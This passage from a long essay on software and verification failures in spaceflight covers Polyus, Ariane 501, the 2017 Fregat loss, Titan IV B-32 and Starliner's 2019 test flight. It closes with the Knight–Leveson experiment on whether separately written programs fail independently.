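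One run on an existing rig would very likely have exposed the fault, whatever the state of Soviet management. The investigators evidently thought Kharkov could have done this run, because they explained why every other site could not have and gave no such explanation for Kharkov.

Haste is also an incomplete explanation for the loss of Polyus. Energia flew on the same night, under the same ministry and in much the same hurry, and it worked. Grondine's entry *Polyus* mentions that managers launched the rocket without the full ground firing they had originally wanted, because the test facility was late. Energia tipped sharply as it left the pad, which frightened the launch crew, but the control specialists had predicted this movement and the rocket steadied within a couple of seconds. Haste made an undetected fault more likely, but it did not determine whether a fault would get through or which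 one it would be.

The reply about the cheap test seems right about Polyus, but it is weaker as an objection to Leveson because it doesn't explain why nobody ran a test that cost so little. If Elektropribor had only changed the tag after the accident, the next spacecraft could have failed through some other forgotten connection. Elektropribor could have covered both faults with a rule that nobody may launch until the full sequence has run in real time and someone has compared the records with the plan. That rule would cost little to follow, and it is exactly the kind of control Leveson recommends. The two sides disagree more about how to describe the accident than about what Elektropribor should have done.

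They do lead to different treatment of the people involved. According to The Space Review, the authorities reprimanded or demoted some of the staff after the loss. Such punishment makes sense if an individual's carelessness caused the loss. It does much less to address the problem of a control system's developer running the only remaining test, and it gives the next engineer who finds an awkward recording a reason to keep quiet.

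### What "more than 80 per cent" counted

The official conclusion was much more favourable to the flight than to the people who had checked the control system. Its figure of more than 80 per cent was the share of launch tasks fulfilled, with reaching orbit counted the same as any other task. The figure also took account of a decision on 13 May 1987, two days before launch, to limit the experiments with targets, so the cancelled work did not count against Polyus.

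The investigators must have based their count on a list other than the ten experiments in the original flight programme. *Skif* lists all four applied experiments as carried out, along with one of the six geophysical experiments and parts of two others. That makes five complete experiments out of ten, or seven if the partial ones count in full.

The flight deserved some of the credit, because it proved that Energia could carry a huge load on its side and measured the forces that Buran would have to withstand. The carbon-fibre nose fairing also worked, and engineers later used the design to launch modules for the Mir space station. The investigators added that the completed tasks covered almost all of the "new and problematic solutions" due for testing on the flight. The part that failed counted as neither new nor problematic, since it came from a spacecraft that had already flown.

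VP-3, one of the four applied experiments, was supposed to test the principles of building very large spacecraft, including their control systems. *Skif* lists it among the experiments that Polyus completed.

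## Ariane 5 in 1996 and Fregat in 2017: proven logic in a new setting

Nine years after the loss of Polyus, a European programme lost a rocket in much the same way, so the problem was not peculiar to the Soviet Union. Polyus had a rushed schedule, a borrowed service block and a skipped test, whereas investigators praised the European programme's engineering and documentation.

### An alignment program that ran too long

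Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, from Kourou in French Guiana, and broke up about half a minute after lift-off. The European Space Agency (ESA) and CNES, the French space agency, appointed an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The board's July report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to software that had no use after lift-off.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The unit calculated the rocket's attitude and velocity and sent them to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, practically the same as those on Ariane 4.

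Before a launch, each unit must determine which way is down and which way is north. This alignment takes 45 minutes or more and relies on the rocket standing still. On Ariane 4, the countdown could stop in the last few seconds, after the units had switched to flight mode. The designers let the alignment function run for 50 seconds in flight mode so that the crew could resume a stopped countdown without repeating the alignment. Crews used this feature once, in 1989.

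Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature. Its engineers kept it so that the two rockets' units would stay alike. The board presumed that they were reluctant to change software that worked. The function therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of the flight, treating the rocket's real movements as sensor errors. One of its results was the horizontal bias, a number that depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4.

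### One step above 32,767

The program calculated the horizontal bias as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format that can hold enormous values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. Sixteen bits have 65,536 possible patterns, half of which usually represent negative numbers, so the range is −32,768 to 32,767. On some computers, adding one to 32,767 gives −32,768, and the program continues with the wrong value. The computer on Ariane 5 raised an error instead.

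By a rough calculation, the conversion had a wide safety margin on Ariane 4. On Ariane 5, the bias passed the limit of 32,767 about 30 seconds after lift-off. If it rose steadily and in proportion to horizontal velocity, it was growing by about 1,090 a second. On Ariane 4 it would have grown a fifth as fast and reached only about 8,700, roughly a quarter of the limit, when the function stopped at 40 seconds.

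The engineers had considered this kind of error. They wanted to keep the unit's computer below 80 per cent of its capacity, so they did not protect every conversion. They found seven variables that could cause an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they judged that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to this. The board found no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables, and the code contained no reference to the reasons for leaving them unprotected.

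The error itself would probably have done no harm, because the alignment results were useless after lift-off. But the unit's specification required it to respond to any such error by reporting a failure, storing the details in memory and shutting down its processor. The unit could not practically be restarted in flight, because it could not easily work out its attitude again.

The backup unit shut down 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and at about 39 seconds the force of the air began to tear it apart. The breakup triggered the self-destruct system, as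 designed.

### Why the second computer was no help

Two identical units protect well against broken hardware. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking during a flight, and the failures were independent, both would break in only one flight in a million. But if a flight has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a mistake in their shared program, both units fail in one flight in a thousand, because they run the same instructions on nearly the same measurements.

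On Ariane flight 501, the main computer could not switch to the backup unit because the backup had already stopped for the same reason as the active one. Both units were physically healthy when they shut down. This was a common-cause failure, and the rule requiring a faulty unit to shut down made it worse. Turning off a broken computer makes sense if a working one can take over. The board led by Lions found that people in the Ariane programme tended to think only about random hardware failures and treated software as correct until someone showed otherwise. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until shown to be correct, and suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates of attitude.

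Separate teams could also have written different programs for the two units, but they might have made the same mistake, because both would have worked from the same specification, which did not include the new trajectory.

### The real unit and the real trajectory

The Ariane engineers ran more tests than the Polyus team, but they never put the actual unit through a simulated Ariane 5 flight. The supplier tested the unit rigorously against environmental conditions, some harsher than Ariane 5 was expected to produce. The supplier did not test it with the new rocket's countdown or trajectory, because the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of its specification. Testers could have mounted the unit on a turntable to reproduce the rocket's rotation and fed in artificial accelerometer signals. The board concluded that this would have exposed the fault.

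A second chance came at a simulation facility, where engineers ran many complete flights with real equipment. These were closed-loop tests, in which the simulated rocket responds to the steering commands and the resulting motion changes the next set of measurements. However, software models took the place of both inertial units. Engineers had originally planned to include the real units and feed them simulated signals, but in 1992 the project dropped the idea. It gave several reasons:

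- The units should already count as fully qualified from the tests on the equipment alone.
- The facility's electronics could not produce signals as precise as the navigation software needed.
- Engineers could simulate failures with a model but not with real equipment.
- The units worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulation in steps of six, which complicated the connection.

The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but disagreed with the decision. It preferred a less precise test with the real units, since engineers could establish the guidance's precision by other means. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the flight's actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

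The project decided to omit this test four years before launch, whereas the run in Kharkov was skipped in a last-minute rush. Most of the project's reasons were about the difficulty of the test, but the first depended on the units already working, which was part of what the test should have checked.

Telemetry was also incomplete in both accidents. Polyus did not measure its amplifiers' power, and Ariane 5 could transmit failure details only from whichever inertial unit stopped first. Investigators had to recover the other unit from the mangrove swamp and savanna near the launch pad to read its memory. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* lists better telemetry among the agency's corrective measures, along with simulations of real trajectories on the units' electronics.

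### Would a written contract have saved Ariane 501?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) proposed a simpler remedy in *Design by Contract*, a widely read magazine article. They called the accident a "reuse specification error" and thought the worst mistake was to reuse software without a precise statement of the conditions under which it worked.

Design by Contract is a way of writing software in which each module has an explicit precondition, which must be true before it runs, and an explicit postcondition, which it guarantees when it finishes. Jézéquel and Meyer proposed the precondition `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias` for the conversion on Ariane. They asked whether such a contract would have prevented the crash and answered "probably yes".

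Jézéquel and Meyer gave three ways it could have helped. Testers could have switched on automatic checks of the condition. The checks could have stayed on in flight, although they doubted that the computer had enough spare capacity. Most importantly, reviewers would have seen the condition and checked whether every use of the module met it. Tom DeMarco, a well-known writer on software projects, agreed in a letter to the magazine and thought almost no other defence would have caught the problem.

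Ken Garlington, who developed flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, examined what this would have required in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997). He noted that the programmers would first have had to write the condition, although they believed the value could not get too high. They would also have had to write it correctly, and he found mistakes in the published example. Its input is already an integer, but the error happened while the computer was converting a floating-point number to an integer. The example also sets no lower limit, so it would accept a negative number too large to fit in 16 bits.

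The article has other slips of this kind. *Put it in the contract*, another web version, gives the limit as $2^{16}$, which applies to an unsigned integer, while the other version correctly gives $2^{15}$ for a signed one. The slip is harmless in a magazine column, but it shows how easily someone can write down the wrong limit even after the accident has drawn attention to it.

Reviewers would then have needed to know what values the bias could reach on Ariane 5. Garlington noted that the unit's supplier did not have the trajectory in its specification and that another company was responsible for the whole rocket. The senior people who could have compared the two might also have been the ones who agreed to leave the trajectory out. Automatic checks during testing would not have helped either, since nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. If the checks had stayed on in flight, a violation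 would have raised an error, which would have shut the unit down under the existing rules.

Garlington preferred an integrated test because it could expose the fault even if no one suspected that particular variable. Robert Dewar, a computer scientist and advocate of Ada, the language of the Ariane code, thought almost any extra care at this point could have prevented the loss. He considered precise interfaces a good idea but was not convinced that a different programming language would have saved the rocket. This criticism had some force because Meyer's company sold Eiffel, the language the article promoted. In the same online debate, Wes Groleau, a software engineer, suggested replacing "probably would have" with "might have".

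Jézéquel replied that the article had a more modest purpose. He agreed that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but insisted that engineers had to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new system. Meyer and Gillon (2000) were still debating the issue in a newsgroup three years later. Gillon objected that the Ariane engineers had reused the whole inertial unit rather than a software module. If so, they had little reason to open its code and might never have seen a condition written there.

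The critics seem right about "probably". Jézéquel and Meyer describe the original analysis as correct for Ariane 4, but the board found that the engineers had not fully understood what values the bias could take after lift-off. A contract written by the same engineers might simply have recorded their confidence in that analysis.

However, the critics' case against contracts in the code applies less well to a written limit for the whole unit. The board wanted to require such a declaration for every mission-critical device, and thought it would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. A line such as "valid only if horizontal velocity stays below this value for the first 40 seconds" would have been hard to ignore when the partners discussed whether the trajectory mattered. An integrated test is still the stronger remedy, because it doesn't depend on someone having noticed the limit.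 But people have to approve the test, and the Ariane project cancelled its integrated test partly because it trusted the unit.

### Fregat's first flight from Vostochny

Fregat is an upper stage, a small vehicle with its own engine that sits on top of a Soyuz rocket and carries satellites the rest of the way to orbit. Engineers began developing it in 1998, and by late 2017 it had flown about 60 times from Baikonur, from Plesetsk in northern Russia and from Kourou. On 28 November 2017 it made its first flight from Vostochny, Russia's new spaceport in the Far East, carrying the weather satellite Meteor-M 2-1 and 18 smaller satellites.

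The Soyuz worked and released Fregat slightly short of orbital speed, much as Energia had released Polyus. About a minute later, Fregat fired its engine in the wrong direction and fell into the North Atlantic with all 19 satellites.

Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, published its commission's findings two weeks after the launch. According to Glavkosmos' *ROSCOSMOS. SOYUZ-2.1b FAILURE INVESTIGATION COMMISSION OUTPUTS* (2017), Fregat's attitude-control algorithm had a hidden flaw that did not appear in earlier flights, but the commission found no errors in the flight software. Both findings can be true if the code correctly carried out a faulty algorithm. Alexander Ivanov, the agency's first deputy head, gave reporters a similar account in Interfax's *Nov 28 accident after launch from Vostochny caused by upper stage algorithm*. He said that the stage had worked according to the algorithm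 set in 1998, but that the control system had determined its orientation incorrectly after separation. He also said that the problem involved an angle of 180 degrees, which could arise only at Vostochny, on launches to the near-polar orbits that weather satellites use. In TASS's *Next launch from Vostochny spaceport to take place in late January 2018* (2017), he described the result as a wrong turn.

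The angles appear in RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz fails to deliver 19 satellites from Vostochny*, which relies partly on industry sources. The official findings do not include them, but they fit Ivanov's description.

Soyuz and Fregat have separate guidance systems, each with a platform that gyroscopes hold in a fixed direction. The two systems' reference axes differ by ten degrees. After lift-off from Vostochny, the rocket had to roll 174 degrees to head the right way, while rolls at the other sites had normally stayed within 140 degrees in either direction. Each guidance system then returned its platform to zero by the shorter route. Soyuz's platform turned back 174 degrees. Fregat's was at 184 degrees, so its shorter route was forward another 176 degrees, to 360.

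A direction of 360 degrees is the same as zero, but Fregat's computer treated it as a 360-degree error. When the stage separated, its thrusters began an unnecessary full turn. The stage turned at about one degree per second and had gone only about 60 degrees when the main engine fired.

Programmers commonly avoid this problem by reducing every angle to the shortest turn before acting on it. If $\theta$ is the measured angle in degrees and the target is zero, the remaining error is

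$$e = \big((\theta + 180) \bmod 360\big) - 180,$$

where "mod 360" means the remainder after dividing by 360. For $\theta = 360$ the remainder is 180 and the error is zero, so the stage stays where it is.

It is less clear how the turn misdirected the engine. Seradata's *Soyuz 2-1B Fregat software design fault caused launch failure says Roscosmos* (2017) attributes the wrong direction to the unfinished roll, but a roll about the engine's own axis would not change where the engine pointed. Spaceflight101's *Previously Undetected Software Bug Potential Cause for Soyuz/Fregat Failure* suggests that some of the gyroscopes may have hit a mechanical stop after 60 degrees, causing Fregat to lose its attitude reference. This is plausible, but the commission's published findings do not confirm it.

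### Could anyone have found the Fregat flaw?

According to Interfax, Ivanov said that existing methods of simulating the flight could not have revealed the error. This may be true of the methods Roscosmos used, but a simulation that included Fregat's real algorithm, both guidance systems and the planned angles should have produced the unnecessary turn. The commission ordered new procedures for simulating flights.

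Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of space, complained that the findings did not explain how the mistake had happened or who was responsible. Vadim Lukashevich, an independent expert, objected in *Russian space agency blames satellite loss on programming error* (2017) that Roscosmos was blaming the people who had created the algorithm 20 years earlier instead of those who had failed to check it under the new conditions. His objection is fair, because the designers of 1998 could hardly have tested for a launch pad that did not exist.

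*Failed space launches haunt Russia; Kremlin eyes probe* (Isachenkov, 2017) reported that Rogozin later claimed engineers had programmed the rocket for Baikonur instead of Vostochny, and that Roscosmos denied this. Rogozin's explanation was probably too simple. The algorithm suited Baikonur, Plesetsk and Kourou, and it could fail at Vostochny without anyone loading the wrong launch site.

The more useful explanation, which RussianSpaceWeb attributes to experts, is that better coordination between the two firms that designed the guidance systems could have prevented the loss. Someone on a Russian space forum claimed the firms had exchanged a great deal of paperwork without a single memo about the new pad's alignment. A forum post is weak evidence, but the fault did depend on both designs. The Soyuz roll was acceptable for Soyuz and became dangerous only with Fregat's extra ten degrees.

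### Three old assumptions

| | Polyus | Ariane 501 | Fregat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old assumption | No thruster has to fire after this tag | Horizontal bias stays well below 32,767 | The platform's angle stays below 180 degrees |
| What engineers changed | The tag's purpose and timing | The rocket and its trajectory | The launch site |
| What a test needed | The real logic unit and the full sequence | The unit's real software and the new trajectory | Fregat's real algorithm and that day's angles |

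In all three cases the old assumption had been true for years, and nobody had written it where the next engineers would have to read it. The Ariane partners came closest, because they had discussed the horizontal bias and agreed that it was safe. But Lions and his colleagues found that the volume of documents had hidden this agreement from outside reviewers. Each successful flight under the old conditions made the problem worse by adding to people's confidence without testing the assumption.

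The Polyus engineers deliberately reused an old signal for a new purpose. On Ariane 5 and Fregat, the faulty logic kept its original purpose, so a review of only the software changes would have found nothing to examine. Polyus also lost the ability to correct its attitude, while Ariane 5 and Fregat still had working engines but steered using false information.

The Fregat flaw was the hardest of the three to find by testing. On Polyus the tag cut the power every time, and on Ariane 5 any realistic simulation with the actual software would probably have crossed the limit. Fregat went wrong only if the rocket's roll exceeded 170 degrees, and on this flight it reached 174. According to Glavkosmos, the same launch might have succeeded in summer or with different drop zones for spent stages. So a successful first flight from Vostochny would not have shown that the next was safe, and engineers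 would have had to test the algorithm across the whole range of possible angles.

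## Titan IV in 1999 and Starliner in 2019: independent checks that failed and succeeded

In the American Titan IV programme, an outside company, Analex, was responsible for independently verifying the rocket's flight software, a safeguard that does not appear in the accounts of Polyus or Fregat. A typing error still got through, and in 1999 the US Air Force lost an $800 million satellite and a $433 million launcher because of it. Twenty years later, engineers from Boeing and NASA found a dangerous fault in the Starliner capsule while it was in orbit, and sent up a correction about three hours before it landed. They worked for the capsule's developer and its main customer, so they were less independent than Analex.

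### A constant ten times too small

Titan IV B-32 lifted off from Cape Canaveral on 30 April 1999 carrying a Milstar military communications satellite. Its Centaur upper stage had to fire three times to take Milstar to geosynchronous orbit, 22,300 miles up, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day. Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* quotes the accident board's report and traces the error through each organisation involved.

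Centaur's navigation unit ran two main programs. Honeywell's measured the stage's motion, and Lockheed Martin's used those measurements to steer. Honeywell's program included a roll-rate filter to keep the steering from reacting to fuel sloshing in the satellite. The satellite's manufacturer later decided that the filter was unnecessary, but Lockheed Martin kept it for consistency, much as the Ariane engineers kept their alignment function.

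One of the filter's five constants should have been −1.992476, but a Lockheed Martin engineer entered −0.1992476, and the measured roll rate dropped to zero or nearly zero.

It may seem odd that a constant ten times too small wiped out the signal instead of weakening it. Leveson does not give the filter's formula, but a standard digital filter with five constants has the form

$$y_n = b_0x_n + b_1x_{n-1} + b_2x_{n-2} - a_1y_{n-1} - a_2y_{n-2},$$

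where $x_n$ is the latest measurement and $y_n$ is the latest filtered value. If the stage rolls at a steady rate, the output settles at the true rate multiplied by

$$\frac{b_0+b_1+b_2}{1+a_1+a_2}.$$

Suppose the designers wanted a steady roll rate to pass through the filter unchanged, and the mistyped constant was $a_1$. With the correct $a_1$, the numerator and denominator of the fraction must then be equal. The filter is stable only if $a_2$ lies between 0.992476 and 1, so both are less than 0.008. The typing error raises the denominator to about 1.8 but doesn't change the numerator, so the output falls to less than 0.5% of the true rate.

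Without a usable roll signal, the steering program made the stage roll back and forth until the fuel sloshed in its tanks. The first burn left Centaur tumbling in the wrong parking orbit, and its attitude thrusters used almost 85 per cent of their propellant to steady it. About two minutes into the second burn, it lost control in pitch and yaw as well. The thrusters soon ran out of propellant, and Centaur tumbled throughout the third burn. The tumbling damaged Milstar, which ended up in an orbit of 549 by 3,347 miles. Ground controllers shut it down on 10 May.

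### Seven checks on one number

Lockheed Martin's control designers had sent out the correct constants in December 1997, in a paper memo and an electronic file. When a software engineer was assembling the flight tape in February 1999, the file was no longer at the location given in the memo. He had to gather more than 700 constants from different sources. He started from another file that needed only five changes and typed in the five filter values by hand. He got one exponent wrong, and his supervisor did not check the values.

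| Check | Filter value it used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Designer compares two printouts | Correct value on one, flight value on the other | He misses the wrong exponent |
| Lockheed Martin quality assurance | None; staff look for signatures | Pass |
| Lockheed Martin system test laboratory | Correct design value | Pass |
| Analex-Cleveland reviews the design | Correct design value | Pass |
| Analex-Denver simulates the software | Default value | Pass |
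| Analex-Denver compares data files | Flight value on both sides | The files match |
| Launch-day check of the gyroscopes | Default value | Pass |

Only two of the seven checks used the value that flew. The designer had the best chance of catching the error because he had specified the constant himself, but the two printouts wrote their numbers in different formats. He did not know that a colleague had typed the values in by hand, or that nobody would test them in a simulation before launch. He might have checked more carefully if he had known he was the last person to compare them with the design.

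Analex's Cleveland office verified that the autopilot's design was right, and its Denver office verified that the software carried out the design. Neither office checked whether the typed number was right. Denver did compare the flight constants with a reference list, but Lockheed Martin had built that list from the constants the designer had signed off, so it contained the same wrong number. Analex was a separate company, but for this number it depended on the developer's records, as KB Salyut had depended on Elektropribor's diagrams.

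The test engineers at Lockheed Martin and Analex-Denver could have used the real flight constants but believed that they couldn't. Lockheed Martin's laboratory had been built to run them, but the company had lost that knowledge through a series of mergers. Analex-Denver thought its simulation, which treated the vehicle as a rigid body, would not test the filter enough. Both organisations learned after the accident that a run with the flight constants would have exposed the error.

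Leveson warns against this kind of hindsight in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. Anyone can name a test that would have caught a known fault, but it is hard to show that engineers would have chosen it beforehand. The warning applies less here than usual, because the engineers didn't need to suspect the roll filter to choose the right test. They only had to load the flight tape, and "test what you fly" was already a general principle in aerospace.

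The error arose in the production of constants, which quality assurance staff had rated as low risk because it had caused no trouble on earlier launches. The Air Force's programme office considered the Centaur software mature and stable, and since 1994 it had cut outside support for monitoring the software by more than half.

### A voicemail a week before launch

After engineers loaded the flight tape on 14 April, the wrong number produced much lower roll rates than Lockheed Martin staff at the launch site expected. They noticed the difference but could not explain it. On Friday 23 April, a guidance engineer left a voicemail for the head of control design in Denver and emailed her own supervisor, who was on holiday.

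The head of control design listened to the message with the engineer who had specified the constants, and they called the supervisor once he was back. He couldn't find the email and promised to call back. By the time he did, the engineer who knew the constants best had left the office. The two managers agreed that the new flight tape explained the change in the readings. They were right about that but did not ask whether the tape was correct. Nobody in Denver spoke to the guidance engineer or asked for a printout of what she had seen.

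On launch day another engineer noticed the low rates. An upright rocket on the pad at Cape Canaveral turns with the Earth, which gives it a roll of about seven degrees an hour. The navigation unit showed no roll. The engineer checked the gyroscopes, but the checking program used default constants and found nothing wrong. A colleague also saw the readings as the service tower rolled back but had no reference value to compare them with.

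Unlike the undecoded Polyus records, which never reached anyone who could interpret them, a warning on Titan reached the designer of the filter, but he did not connect it with a wrong constant. Leveson suggests that Titan had no formal system for reporting such problems, or that people did not know about it or use it. The accident board found that staff were confused about how to handle the readings because they had classed them as a "concern" rather than a "deviation".

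Giving the guidance engineer the power to halt the countdown might not have been enough, since her superiors had offered her a plausible explanation. A stricter rule would probably have worked better, one that barred launch until someone had explained any odd reading by checking it against the actual data. Under that rule, the staff in Denver would have had to look up the constant.

Graham Warwick reported in Flight International that a review team had criticised Lockheed Martin for merging its quality control with the group responsible for corrective action, and that the company promised to separate them again. This was reasonable, but it would not by itself have led anyone to test the flight tape in a simulator.

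### Starliner's clock

Starliner is a capsule that Boeing developed to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Its first orbital test flight, which carried no crew, launched on 20 December 2019. Like Polyus, it had to fire its own engines after separating from its rocket to reach a stable orbit. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) puts the planned burn 31 minutes into the flight.

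Starliner took its mission time from its Atlas V rocket. It was supposed to read the rocket's clock only in the final phase of the countdown, after the rocket had set the correct launch time. Boeing's software left out that condition, so the capsule read the clock too early and its mission time was 11 hours ahead. After separation it performed manoeuvres for the wrong part of the mission and missed the burn. *Message from Jared Isaacman* (Isaacman, 2026), a letter from NASA's administrator, lists excessive thruster firings, heavy propellant use and ten thrusters "declared failed off" among the consequences. Radio interference made it harder for flight controllers to step in. They got the capsule into a stable orbit, but it no longer had enough propellant to reach the station.

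Boeing had tested the capsule's software together with the rocket's, but ended the test at separation. John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager for Starliner, told reporters that continuing through the first burn would have revealed the problem, according to SpaceNews. He said the team had divided the mission into separate tests because a full run from launch to docking took more than a day. That explains why the team didn't run the test all the way to docking, but not why it stopped at separation, when the burn was due about half an hour after lift-off.

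### A wrong thruster map

Jim Chilton, a senior vice president at Boeing, said engineers looked for other errors where two systems meet because the clock error had been of that kind. We Report Space's *Boeing to Review 1 Million Lines of Starliner Code* (2020) quotes him as saying, "We found one because we went looking."

The fault they found was in the service module, the section behind the crew that carries most of the engines. The crew module controls those engines while the two modules are attached. They separate before re-entry, and a controller in the service module then has to fire that module's thrusters to move it safely away. The controller needs a separate map of commands to valves for this because it is steering a smaller vehicle. Boeing's interface documents included only the map for the joined spacecraft, so the software used the same map before and after separation.

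The service module could therefore have bumped into the crew module, damaging its heat shield or making it wobble. Boeing's laboratory tests had not shown this because the real controller was in use elsewhere for a test firing of the engines, and the engineers replaced it with an emulator, a software stand-in, that did not reveal the missing map. The Ariane project had made a similar substitution with its inertial units.

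Starliner landed about 48 hours after launch. The clock error became apparent about half an hour into the flight, and the team transmitted the corrected software about three hours before landing, so they had at most about 44 hours to find the fault, write a fix and send it. Accounts differ on when and how the fault was found. MIT Technology Review reports that ground crews caught and fixed it the night before the return, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it came to light only a few hours before touchdown. Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software* credits engineers reading code, whereas a member of NASA's safety panel credited ground testing. Reading the code may have raised a suspicion that testing then confirmed.

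The amount of damage the fix prevented is also disputed. Paul Hill of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which independently examines NASA's programmes, warned of a potential "catastrophic spacecraft failure". Boeing said the likely result was unclear. NASA initially found that intervention from the ground had prevented the loss of the vehicle in both cases, according to The Register's *Starliner snafu could've been worse* (2020).

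The panel did not discover the fault, but it showed another benefit of independence by making the fault public. NASA had briefed the panel's members privately, and they mentioned the fault at an open meeting on 6 February 2020. NASA and Boeing held a press call the next day. According to The Space Review's *Starliner software setback*, Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, acknowledged that the details were coming out then only because of that meeting. Doug Loverro, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, defended the earlier silence by saying that the team had found an issue and fixed it.

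### What the Starliner team had that Analex lacked

These two cases might seem to suggest that independence matters less than access. The engineers who checked Starliner in flight worked with the software that was flying and could change it. Analex was organisationally separate from Lockheed Martin but tested values that were not on the rocket.

The comparison is unfair to Analex, however, because the Starliner team already knew that something was wrong. Chilton doubted that Boeing would have found the thruster fault without the clock error, and Boeing's checks before launch had missed both. NASA afterwards promised to improve its own independent verification of software, which suggests that it had not done enough on Starliner either. Analex's work is more like the checks made on Starliner before launch. Both failed for similar reasons, because the testers used a convenient substitute for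 part of the real system or stopped before the part of the flight that mattered.

The biggest difference was probably how suspicious the engineers were. On Titan, the engineers in Denver looked for an innocent explanation for a strange reading. On Starliner, a missed burn had ruled out innocent explanations, so people examined parts of the software that had already passed their tests. An independent team should be that suspicious before anything goes wrong, but this works only if the team can choose its own tests and insist on using the real hardware and data. Analex designed its own verification plan, which Lockheed Martin and the government approved, but the plan did not cover the flight tape.

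The Starliner team also had no trouble getting its finding acted on, because Boeing and NASA controlled the spacecraft. An outside verifier who finds a fault has to persuade someone else to delay, and even a correct finding can end up as an unanswered voicemail if the verifier has neither the authority to hold a launch nor a direct route to someone who does.

The review team that Boeing and NASA set up after the flight recommended changes on most of these points. In March 2020 it listed 61 actions for the two software faults, and it later added 19 for the communications problem. Of the 80, 35 dealt with processes, 21 with testing and simulation, 10 with requirements and only seven with the software itself. The actions included a complete "run for record" test before each flight, using as much real flight hardware as possible, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing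 Starliner's botched first spaceflight* (2020). Mulholland said Boeing would run its tests from launch through docking and from undocking to landing, and would specify in advance which hardware had to be in the laboratory.

### What a caught fault is worth

Independent checking looks cheap compared with the losses it might prevent. A check that costs $C$ pays for itself if it lowers the probability of a loss costing $L$ by more than $C/L$. The Titan accident cost about $1.23 billion. If a simulation with the real flight tape had cost $5 million, an invented and probably generous figure, it would have needed to lower the chance of failure by only about 0.4 percentage points to pay for itself. After Starliner, Boeing took a charge of $410 million, mainly to cover a possible repeat flight.

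Nobody can observe how much independent verification changes the probability of a loss. A verification team can count the faults it reports, but some would have done no harm, and the developer would soon have found others. The team cannot count the losses it prevented. Even the Starliner thruster fault was an unusually clear case, yet Boeing and the safety panel disagreed about what it would have done.

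Comparing projects that have independent verification with projects that don't would not settle how well it works either. NASA requires it mainly for its more important missions, which may also be more complicated and more likely to fail. A fairer experiment would plant known errors in a copy of the software and count how many the verifiers found. The results would still depend on where the experimenters put the errors. Analex, for example, might have caught a planted mistake in the steering code and missed one on the flight tape.

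In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson cites a study by Robyn Lutz of 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Both Starliner faults fit this description. The study supports spending a verification budget on requirements and interfaces, though it covers only two spacecraft and only the errors that testers found, and it does not measure the cost of finding them.

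Boeing's review of Starliner's million or so lines of code gives a rough idea of how many faults reading code can find. Loverro had said at first that nobody knew whether there were two errors or "many hundreds". By 28 February 2020, Boeing had reviewed the more complex parts and most of the simple ones, and had found some gaps in testing but no evidence of further software faults. This is mildly reassuring, but Boeing was checking its own work, and both known faults came from requirements missing from the code or the interface documents. A reader can easily overlook such omissions.

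The number of completed recommendations is no better a measure of safety. NASA and Boeing had closed all the actions by June 2021, as AIAA's *NASA, Boeing Close Out All Actions from Starliner Review* (2021) reported. That August, 13 of the capsule's 24 oxidiser valves failed a test during the countdown to its second flight. Propulsion problems on the first crewed flight, in 2024, led NASA to bring the capsule home without its astronauts. Those were mostly hardware problems, which a software review could hardly have prevented. But in 2026 Aerospace America reported a broader criticism that the investigations of Starliner's earlier flights had not done enough about the root causes of the problems.

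## The Knight–Leveson experiment: do separate checkers fail separately?

Researchers can count how often two separately written programs fail on the same input, though not how many losses independent checking has prevented. That frequency matters to any plan that relies on a second checker, because the second adds little if it tends to miss the same faults as the first.

From the late 1970s, some engineers hoped to get this benefit through N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, the system runs all the versions at once, and a voter takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its slats and flaps, whereas Ariane 5's two inertial units ran identical software. Some advocates thought each version would then need less testing, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. These hopes all depended on separately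 written programs failing independently.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to read up to 100 radar points, check 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fitted inside a circle of a given radius) and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

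The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They used a different set of tests for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the 241 outputs from each run with those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. Any difference counted as a failure. Each input represented an unusual event, and they estimated that a real system would take about 20 years to encounter a million of them.

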